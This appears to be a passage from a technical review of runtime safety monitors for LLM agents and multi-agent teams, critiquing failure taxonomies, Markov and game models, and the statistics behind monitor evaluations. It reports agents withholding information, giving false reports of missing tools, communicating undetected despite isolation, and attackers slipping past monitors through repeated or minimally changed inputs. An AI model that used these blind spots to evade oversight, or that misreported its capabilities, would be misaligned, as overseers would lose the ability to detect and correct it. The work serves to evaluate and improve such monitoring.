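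Messages are harder to follow, because an agent may act on a claim that nobody has checked. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and could not see each other's files. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No agent in any run fetched a document again or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was disabled, although it could have retrieved pages with a shell script. Other agents can accept such a report and stop asking. In a behavioural model that covers only an agent that accepts the report, the resulting decision looks like an ordinary step.

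A monitor may fail to detect that agents are exchanging messages at all. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on a large scale during an attack on the company Hugging Face.

Agents built on one language model also share its weaknesses. A planted text that misleads one will probably mislead the others, and an update to the model can make all five learned chains outdated at once.

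### What a monitor of a team has to observe

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which lists 14 ways in which teams of agents fail. Experts derived the list from 150 traces and agreed closely on how to label traces (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The accompanying dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks for building such teams.

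The 14 modes fall into three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of results. The table takes seven kinds of failure from the taxonomy and adds what a monitor would need to record to detect each one.

| Failure | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | The original request and its limits, next to each action |
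| Missing conditions for ending the run | Which subtasks the whole team has finished |
| Conversation reset | What each agent still has in its context |
| Withholding information | What an agent knew and what it passed on |
| Ignoring another agent's input | Each message and the receiver's next actions |
| Mismatch between reasoning and action | The agent's written reasoning and its tool calls |
| Insufficient or incorrect verification | Which check an agent ran, and on what |

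A trace of one agent's tool calls contains little of this. Even a tool built for teams of agents may cover only part of the list. *LumiMAS* (2025) describes a real-time monitor for multi-agent systems, but concentrates on specification and misalignment failures and leaves most verification failures to future work.

A language model can do much of the labelling. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), MAST's automatic annotator matched the experts' labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. But automatic labels can miss problems inside a run. In *MASIF* (2026), a language model searched 1,828 team traces, 1,048 of them from MAST, for faulty steps. Two people audited 45 of these traces and found 21 further faults in 11 of them.

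The labels could serve as predicates for a learned model, for example "has an agent ignored a message?". General labels may be too coarse for this, so *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) presents AdaMAST, which derives failure labels from a team's own traces without human annotation. These include labels specific to a role or a subject.

MAST also has gaps, because most of the failures it covers show up in the trace as an unfinished task or a wrong answer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) collects failures that no detector caught in a working system and that people discovered hours to months later. A monitor that learns only from visible failures would treat such runs as safe.

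### A joint model

The most direct remedy is one Markov chain for the whole team, in which each state combines one state from every agent. If each of five agents has four predicates and therefore 16 states, the joint model has up to 16⁵ = 1,048,576 states, compared with a total of 80 in five separate models.

A model checker can handle a million states, but the logs rarely contain enough steps to cover them. A thousand team runs of 35 steps each contain 35,000 steps, so they can visit at most 3.3% of the joint states. Smoothing would have to supply the probabilities for the rest.

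A smaller joint model keeps only what the agents share. In the example with two coding agents, it is enough to change the predicate "have the tests passed since the last edit?" so that it counts edits by either agent. The model then needs no additional states, but the monitor has to receive both agents' edits in the correct order. Someone also has to know in advance that these agents affect each other through edits.

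Existing logs may be unsuitable for this. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) applied a detector for one kind of conflict over shared data to 600 traces from the MAST dataset and found no cases. According to the paper, MAST describes failed tasks in records of conversations and tool calls, while these conflicts arise in records of shared data. The result does not show that such conflicts are rare where agents share data.

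When agents belong to different organisations, a joint log may not exist. Shekkizhar and colleagues could compare each agent's claims with what had happened in its files only because they ran every agent themselves. They note that an outside observer without those records cannot tell whether the statement "this document was not provided" is a mistake or a lie.

### Stochastic games

Koohestani suggests extending AgentGuard with stochastic games and the tool PRISM-games. The suggestion takes up one sentence, and AgentGuard does not implement it.

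A stochastic game extends an MDP to several decision-makers, called players. Each agent can be a player, and so can an attacker or a human user. The players' choices together determine the probabilities of the next state. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) explains that PRISM-games handles turn-based games, where one player decides in each state, and concurrent games, where the players decide at the same time without knowing each other's choices.

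Suppose a coding agent can test and commit in either of two time slots, and a second agent must make one edit in either slot. The commit is unsafe if they choose the same slot, because the edit then falls between the test and the commit, and safe otherwise. The probability of a safe commit depends on what one assumes about the agents.

| Assumption | Probability of a safe commit |
|---|---|
| The agents choose together to keep the commit safe | 100% |
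| The second agent works against the first, and they choose at the same time | 50% |
| The second agent works against the first and sees its choice | 0% |
| The agents follow their observed habits | 38% |

The first three rows are values of a game. The coding agent can guarantee the 50% by choosing its slot at random, since the second agent then matches it half the time. For the last row, suppose that in the logs the coding agent takes the first slot 80% of the time and the second agent takes it 70%. They then choose different slots with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%.

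Players may also have different goals without being opponents. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for such cases. It computes a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The strategies must form an equilibrium in every state of the game, and the method selects the equilibrium with the highest combined result for the players. The paper applies the method to examples such as network protocols and robot navigation.

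If both agents in the example aim for a safe commit, two equilibria give a 100% chance of success: the coding agent takes the first slot and the other agent the second, or the reverse. A model checker would report this 100% chance, but if the agents act on different equilibria, they both choose the same slot and the commit is unsafe.

A game shows what agents could achieve or guarantee, but a monitor must predict what they are likely to do. Pmin and Pmax have the same limitation for a single agent. The assumption that players choose well is also doubtful for language-model agents, since an agent that forgets half a conversation is not following an equilibrium. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) says that many of the team failures it describes involve agents "failing incompetently", through unreliability rather than strategy.

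Game models are more useful when one player really is an opponent. If an attacker writes some of the messages, it makes sense to compute the worst case over the attacker's choices, and the model can still use behaviour estimated from logs for the other agents.

Modelling the agents as players in a game does not make the joint model smaller, since its states still combine those of all the agents. If five agents each have four actions, a single state also has 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of actions. The builder must also specify a goal for every player, and has to guess it for an agent that belongs to another company.

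### Contracts for messages

Bensalem and colleagues propose extending their contracts to messages between agents. A further layer would check where each instruction came from by following the chain of authorisation back to a verified person. They call this the most important extension of their framework but have not worked it out.

Such a layer could prevent a failure that Shekkizhar and colleagues observed, where an agent passes on a task but drops or changes the task's limits. Suppose a user allows $500 for a laptop, and the coordinating agent tells a buying agent only to "buy the laptop". If the message had to carry the user's limit, a monitor could reject any purchase above $500. The three-layer design already combines limits in this way within one robot, applying the lowest speed limit and every layer's list of forbidden areas.

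However, the more contracts a team has, the more reliable each one must be to give the same overall guarantee. Five agents with four contracts each have 20 contracts. If each holds 99% of the time, the simple bound guarantees only an 80% chance that all 20 hold. For a 99% guarantee, each contract has to hold 99.95% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 independent tests of each contract without a failure, compared with about 300 to show that a contract holds 99% of the time.

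When agents answer each other, the layers also lose their clear order. If each agent's guarantee depends on correct messages from the other, neither guarantee can be established first. A separate contract for each message avoids this circularity, because each message then depends only on earlier ones. But the chance of a failure grows over the conversation. If each message has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 200 messages can be as high as 20%.

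*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes a record that could support such checks. Each entry contains the acting agent and its role, the action and its result, links to the supporting evidence, and the outcome of any checks. The paper also uses the word "contract", but for a yes-or-no test of an entry or a trace, with no probability involved. One contract allows an action with outside effects only if an agent has run a verification step shortly before. Another restricts each agent to its own list of services. A mediator then allows, rewrites or blocks each proposed action.

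A third contract is meant to detect teams that make no progress. It counts unfinished subtasks, pending approvals and retries, and fails if this total has not fallen at any point within a set number of steps. If two agents are each waiting for the other's approval, the total stays at two and the monitor raises an alarm. But if one agent keeps closing a subtask and the other keeps opening a new one, the total alternates between one and two, so it falls on every second step and the contract never fails. A learned Markov chain could reveal this loop through a high expected number of steps.

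Paduraru and colleagues also measure how unsupported claims spread. Their method splits the team's final answer into single claims and counts those without evidence. If an answer contains ten claims, three of them unsupported, and later steps relied on two of those three, the rate of unsupported claims is 30% and the propagation rate is 20%. Because the count starts from the final answer, it misses a false claim that led an agent to delete a file but doesn't appear in that answer.

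To test a team, they propose searching for the smallest disturbance, such as a delayed reply or a planted note, that breaks a contract. They also propose injecting ordinary faults and measuring how often the team detects and repairs them in time. They report no experiment, so their work does not show how many failures the contracts would catch or how many harmless actions they would block.

### Checking what the messages claim

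A record of origin can show that a message came from an authorised agent, but not that its content is true. Bensalem and colleagues cite attacks in which a series of true statements leads an agent to a false conclusion. The content therefore needs checking too, and one proposal is for agents to compare their reasoning.

*Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026) tested this with two small models from 2024, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Each model answered multiple-choice questions alone, then read the other's reasoning and answered again. The reported percentages correspond to 58 questions on cybersecurity, 110 on machine learning and 98 on networking. In the table, "corrected" counts wrong answers that became right, and "spoiled" counts right answers that became wrong.

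| Model and subject | Correct alone | Correct after the exchange | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, cybersecurity | 60.3% | 93.1% | 20 | 1 |
| Phi-3, machine learning | 94.5% | 98.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Phi-3, networking | 83.7% | 91.8% | 11 | 3 |
| Gemma-2, cybersecurity | 87.9% | 93.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma-2, machine learning | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma-2, networking | 90.8% | 89.8% | 5 | 6 |

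The weaker model gained most. A third model, Llama 3.2, then chose a final answer from the revised answers and the original reasoning. It was right on 250 of the 266 questions, compared with 245 for Gemma-2 alone. It corrected 18 of Gemma-2's wrong answers but got 13 questions wrong that Gemma-2 had got right, so the net gain could easily be due to chance.

These counts also give estimates of the step probabilities that a joint Markov model would need. Over all subjects, Gemma-2 corrected 14 of its 21 wrong answers after reading Phi-3's reasoning, and changed 10 of its 245 right answers to wrong ones. At these rates, the exchange raises accuracy only if the receiving agent is wrong on more than about 6% of questions. A monitor could therefore pass messages to an agent in subjects where it often fails and withhold them where it is reliable, but it would need separate rates for each subject.

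The paper also defines a detector, which measures how much two agents' reasoning differs in meaning:

distance = 1 − similarity

A large distance is meant to signal that an answer may be unreliable, but Sakib and Das do not report how many errors this detector finds or how many false alarms it raises. In their experiment, the models exchanged reasoning on every question, whatever the distance, so the results measure the effect of the exchange, not the monitoring.

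A separate verifier could settle disagreements. *ExComm* (2026) does this for agents working on the same problem in parallel, and reports higher performance with every model it tested. It also warns that a verifier can mislead the agents if it is repeatedly wrong.

Neither method detects a mistake that the agents agree on. Two agents built on the same language model can make the same error for the same reason. Their reasoning is then nearly identical, so the distance between them is close to zero and a verifier has no disagreement to settle.

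## How these monitors are tested, and what the tests leave unknown

The evidence for these monitors comes from a few small experiments. ProbGuard has the fullest results, which a team including Wang, Wei and Sun reported in two versions. *Pro2Guard* (Wang et al., 2025) is the earlier one. The table compares the tests of the main systems.

| Monitor | Agent in the test | Runs or traces | Property | Compared with | False alarms | Guarantee |
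|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koohestani: AgentGuard | RepairAgent, built on GPT-3.5 | No figure | Success, number of cycles, no fix written | Nothing | No figure | Probabilities without an error bound |
| Koohestani and colleagues: TriCEGAR | Simple file agent with random operations | 1,000 normal, 1,000 anomalous | Success, failure, unusual runs | Nothing | "High number", no rate | Bounds for the learned model only |
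| Wang and Sun: ProbGuard, household | GPT-4o mini | 30 per task | No unsafe combination of conditions | AgentSpec, on tokens and effort | No figure | PAC, but only with far more traces |
| Wang and Sun: ProbGuard, driving | Apollo, self-driving software that uses no language model | 30 per scenario | Three traffic laws, no collision | REDriver | 0%, 75% or 100%, depending on θ | PAC, but only with more traces |
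| Skurka and colleagues: interval model | Planes, robots, a board game | Simulator runs, as many as the method requests | Low risk of reaching a dangerous state | Monitor with single probabilities | Few in small models | Correct ranges in the limit of unlimited data |
| Pandya and colleagues: ReGuard | Three Llama agents (driving) | 400,000 training iterations | No collision | Retrained Llama Guard and others | 1% of recoverable actions | None |
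| Solko-Breslin and colleagues: Datalog monitor | Recorded shell commands and agent runs | 197 and 377 | No leak of sensitive data | Praline and two simpler methods | At most 1.7% of blocked actions | Upper bound, if the detectors' error rates are right |

None of these papers tests a learned Markov monitor on a current frontier agent. The only measured results for such a monitor on a language-model agent come from ProbGuard, which used household tasks and GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

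The false-alarm column mixes different units. ReGuard's 1% is a share of actions, while ProbGuard's percentages are shares of safe driving runs. Over a long run, a small false-alarm rate per action can produce a much larger rate per run. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of tool calls, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 30% of 35-call runs.

Tests also have to report both kinds of error together, because a low rate of one can hide a high rate of the other. In Pandya and colleagues' driving test, an untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrongly flagged only 3% of recoverable actions, but it also recognised only 5% of unrecoverable ones, so it was approving nearly everything. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made the opposite mistake and flagged 94% of recoverable actions.

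### Do the probabilities come true?

A tester can check a monitor's 20% risk estimates by collecting the runs in which it reported about 20%, letting them finish and counting how many end in a violation. If the monitor is calibrated, about a fifth will. The monitor must not intervene, because an intervention could change the outcome. Each run should count only once at each level of risk, since a run that stays in one state for a long time would otherwise contribute the same prediction dozens of times.

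Wang and Sun call ProbGuard's probabilities well calibrated but report no test of this kind. Their false-alarm figures allow a partial check. If a monitor is calibrated, more than half of the runs in which it reports a probability of remaining safe below 50% must go on to a violation. In the driving test, the reported probability fell below 50% at some point in 75% of the safe runs. If ProbGuard was calibrated, there must therefore have been at least 75 runs with a violation for every 100 safe runs, so at least 43% of all runs in those scenarios ended in a violation. Wang and Sun do not give the actual share. If it was well below 43%, the monitor was overstating the risk.

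A calibrated monitor can still be useless, such as when it reports the same 15.6% risk for urgent and ordinary issues in the commit example. Testers will notice this only if they check the two groups separately.

Monitors that report an upper bound, such as the Datalog monitor, need a one-sided version of the test. Among actions with a bound of 20%, at most 20% should turn out to be violations. A much lower share would be consistent with the bound, but it would mean the monitor blocks many harmless actions.

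Estimating a failure rate near 20% to within five percentage points takes about 250 runs, and a rate near 50% takes almost 400. High levels of risk take many more runs to check because few runs reach them. If one run in 100 reaches a reported risk of 50%, a tester needs about 40,000 runs to collect 400 examples.

### Is the warning early enough to use?

*Pro2Guard* reports that its monitor predicted every traffic violation and collision, 0.77 to 38.66 seconds in advance. In the later version of the paper, these times are for the threshold θ = 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run. These results don't show that the monitor can distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones, because a program that raised an alarm at the start of every run would also detect every violation, and would do so earlier.

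Wang and Sun recommend θ = 0.3, where they saw no false alarms. The table gives the average warning times in seconds at both thresholds, next to those of REDriver, an earlier monitor for self-driving cars, at its strictest published setting.

| Scenario | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | ProbGuard, θ = 0.7 | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, first case | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
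| Collision, first case | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Red light, second case | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Red light, third case | 6.22 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| Collision, second case | 12.57 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver in two scenarios and later in three, with no difference in the other two. Wang and Sun conclude that ProbGuard predicts violations earlier, but they give no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so the comparison does not establish which monitor is better. A fair test would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate and compare their warning times.

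A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about two seconds to stop if it brakes hard. Four of the seven warnings at θ = 0.3 leave that much time. The other three come less than a second ahead, and the monitor may run only once a second, so it could miss them. The average of 0.01 seconds is odd because the monitor receives one state every tenth of a second, so about nine runs in ten would have had no advance warning.

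### What happens after the alarm

In the household test, Wang and Sun also measured the effects of two responses to an alarm, halting the run and adding a warning to the agent's prompt. Without a monitor, the agent broke a safety rule in 40.6% of runs and completed its task in 59.4%. These figures add up to 100%, so "completed" apparently means completed without a violation.

Halting runs at random would also prevent violations but leave tasks unfinished, which makes it a useful baseline. The last column of the table gives the calculated violation rate for this baseline, assuming that just enough runs are halted before they begin to lower the completion rate to the level in the same row.

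| Response | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed | Violations with random halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 28.1% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 13.9% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 32.7% |

ProbGuard does better than random halting in every row, so its predictions are informative. But at θ = 0.9, random halting would achieve almost 90% of the reduction in violations. The 93.6% reduction that Wang and Sun report in the abstract of *Pro2Guard* comes from this setting, in which the agent finished about one task in ten.

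Warning the agent gives a much better result. Per 100 tasks, it prevented about 27 violations and cost 12 completed tasks, while halting at the same threshold prevented 38 and cost 49. (The abstract of *Pro2Guard* credits the warnings with 80.4% task completion. The later version explains that this is a share of the tasks the agent completes without a monitor, and the actual completion rate is 47.7%.)

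Some of this benefit may come from the reminder itself rather than its timing. A fixed line in every prompt, telling the agent to follow the safety rule, would add almost no overhead and need no model. Wang and Sun report no comparison between ProbGuard and a fixed reminder, but they do compare it with AgentSpec, their earlier system, which enforces hand-written rules. ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens than AgentSpec, but they give no violation or completion rate for AgentSpec on these tasks.

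Comparison with a simple baseline can change how impressive a result looks. In Pandya and colleagues' driver-assistance test, ReGuard's prompt included the correct action. A simulated driver who received its advice at every step reached the goal in 84.9% of runs, compared with 82.4% when the advice came from the untrained model ReGuard was built from, apparently with the same prompt. Training made a clearer difference for a simulated driver who ignored advice that did not sound urgent, raising the success rate from 42.9% to 53.3%.

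A step limit is the natural baseline for AgentGuard. RepairAgent stops after 40 cycles, so to improve on that limit, a learned model would have to identify repairs that will fail well before then, without ending slow ones that would have succeeded. Koohestani suggests automatic termination when the expected number of cycles is very high, but does not compare this method with a lower step limit, such as 25 cycles.

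### When violations are rare

Few operators would deploy an agent that breaks a safety rule in 40% of runs. Suppose instead that only 1% of runs are unsafe, and that a monitor detects 95% of these and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are unsafe, and the monitor correctly warns about 95 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms in the 9,900 safe runs, so only 95 of its 590 warnings (16%) are correct.

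With r for the share of unsafe runs, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

P(unsafe | warning) = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

On a benchmark where 40.6% of runs are unsafe, 93% of the same monitor's warnings would be correct. This share is higher only because violations are more common, so a high share of correct warnings on such a benchmark is a poor predictor of the share in ordinary use. At a violation rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1% for half of the warnings to be correct.

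DreamGuard, the monitor trained on labelled traces, was tested on AgentDojo. If 1% of runs were unsafe and its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same as in that test, about one in 39 of its warnings would be correct.

At 16%, there are about five unnecessary warnings for each useful one. That is acceptable if a warning only adds a reminder to the prompt, but probably not if it halts the run, unless the violation is as serious as deleting a customer's database.

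### How many runs a test needs

Rare violations also take many runs to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent with its monitor breaks a rule in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a violation. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. If one violation occurs, the test needs about 4,700 runs in total.

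Such a test would show that the agent and monitor are safe together, but the agent might have been just as safe alone, so measuring the monitor's contribution also requires runs without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a monitor halves the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 4,700 runs with the monitor and as many without it.

The runs also have to be independent. Three thousand runs could be 100 attempts at each of 30 tasks. If the agent always breaks the rule on certain tasks and never on others, this is a sample of only 30. Even if no violations were seen, the agent could still break the rule on 9.5% of all tasks.

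Paduraru and colleagues propose a test protocol that covers many of these points, although they have not yet applied it. A tester runs each task several times with different random seeds, reports confidence intervals, and counts broken safety contracts separately from failed tasks. The tests cover normal operation, ordinary faults such as timeouts, and deliberately chosen disturbances. The tester also compares an agent without controls to versions with increasingly strict controls, which would show what each control adds.

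Some details of the protocol would mislead in a test of rare violations. It applies exact confidence intervals to the total number of runs, which treats 100 attempts at one task as 100 different tasks. Resampling whole tasks would avoid this. One of its reliability measures counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. For safety, it is more relevant to count a task as failed if any attempt breaks a rule, because an agent that breaks a rule in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of breaking it at least once in ten.

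The protocol's mean time between failures has a similar problem. It averages the number of steps until the first failure or, if there is none, until the end of the episode. If 200 episodes of 100 steps contain two failures, the average cannot exceed 100 steps, although the agent fails only about once every 10,000 steps. Dividing the total number of steps by the number of failures gives a much better estimate.

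Small samples make the published rates for ProbGuard hard to interpret. If a monitor raises no false alarms in six independent safe runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. With 24 independent runs, the limit would be 12%. Wang and Sun collected safe runs from six driving scenarios but do not give the number of runs. The 75% they report at θ = 0.5 cannot come from only six results, so the 39% limit does not apply directly. It could be 18 out of 24, if they checked one run from each scenario against all four properties, or it could come from a larger set of runs.

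The 100% detection rate comes from seven scenarios. Even if these were a random sample, the monitor could miss about a third of similar scenarios.

### New tasks, new models and attackers

ProbGuard learns a separate chain for each household task, so the results apply to tasks that the operator has already run many times. A coding agent, however, receives a new issue on almost every run. To test a monitor for such an agent, one can divide the tasks into groups, learn the model from all groups but one, and measure calibration, detection and false alarms on the group left out. It also helps to count how often the agent enters states with few or no visits in the logs, because the model's risk estimates for those states are based on little or no data. Performance can drop sharply when the tasks change, as it did when Lin and colleagues moved DreamGuard to AgentDojo.

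A tester can check the effect of changing the language model in a similar way, by keeping the tasks fixed, learning the chain from the old model's logs and applying it to the new model's runs. This shows whether the operator can keep using the monitor while collecting new traces. None of the tests of AgentGuard, TriCEGAR and ProbGuard includes such a change, and ReGuard's three agents all came from one model family.

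For changes of this kind, Paduraru and colleagues define a regression rate, the share of previously passed tasks that fail after the change. It can reveal problems that don't show up in the average pass rate. Suppose an agent passed 160 of 200 tasks before an update and 165 afterwards, but 12 of the original 160 now fail. The regression rate is 7.5%, even though the average pass rate has improved.

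Chance alone can also make an agent appear to regress. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing each task, it will fail about 10% of the tasks it passed once when it next attempts them, even without an update. Replaying stored random seeds removes only some of this variation, because language models can give different outputs even at temperature zero. The tester should therefore run two batches with the old agent and use the difference between them as the baseline.

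Attackers pose a harder problem because they choose their inputs. A 95% detection rate is an average over the attacks that the testers happened to collect. Even if every new attempt had a 95% chance of being detected, independently of the others, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the monitor in 14 attempts. An attacker who learns from failed attempts would probably need fewer. If the model was learned from traces that contain no attacks, its probabilities describe only the agent's ordinary behaviour.

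One way to test for this is to search for inputs on which the monitor fails, instead of drawing them at random. Paduraru and colleagues score each disturbance by how many words it changes, how many faults it introduces and how severe those faults are. They then plot the agent's success rate against the highest score allowed. Plotting a monitor's detection rate in the same way would show whether small changes to the input can defeat it. However, this test would cover only the kinds of disturbance the testers thought of, and a real attacker has no such limit on the score.

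### What small tests are good for

Small tests are reasonable at this stage because AgentGuard and TriCEGAR are prototypes, and their developers first needed to know whether the parts work together. Small tests also find common faults quickly. A fault that affects 10% of runs has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 independent runs. Koohestani and colleagues needed only an artificial file agent to discover that TriCEGAR raised too many false alarms. They suspect the cause is abstract states that are too general. Running a larger test with an expensive agent before fixing this would have been wasteful. Developers may also replace the language model before a long test is finished.

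The objection to such small tests is that 30 runs will usually miss rare and serious violations, for which a safety monitor matters most. Small tests also make it easy to choose a setting that happens to work on the test data. Wang and Sun used the safe driving runs to choose among three thresholds and then reported the 0% false-alarm rate from those same runs. A fresh set of runs could give a higher rate.

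It can be practical to run a software agent thousands of times. At RepairAgent's median of 920 seconds per bug, 3,000 runs take 32 days on one machine, or about three days on ten. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents for their study of randomness. Thousands of runs are much harder to arrange for a physical robot or an agent that spends real money, and using a simulator introduces other errors.

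The next test for a coding agent could be fairly simple. The monitor would record its predictions, without intervening, in a few thousand runs on tasks left out of the learning data. The tester would then compare those predictions with what happened and with a plain step limit. Testing the interventions would take a second set of runs, with the monitor switched on in a random half.
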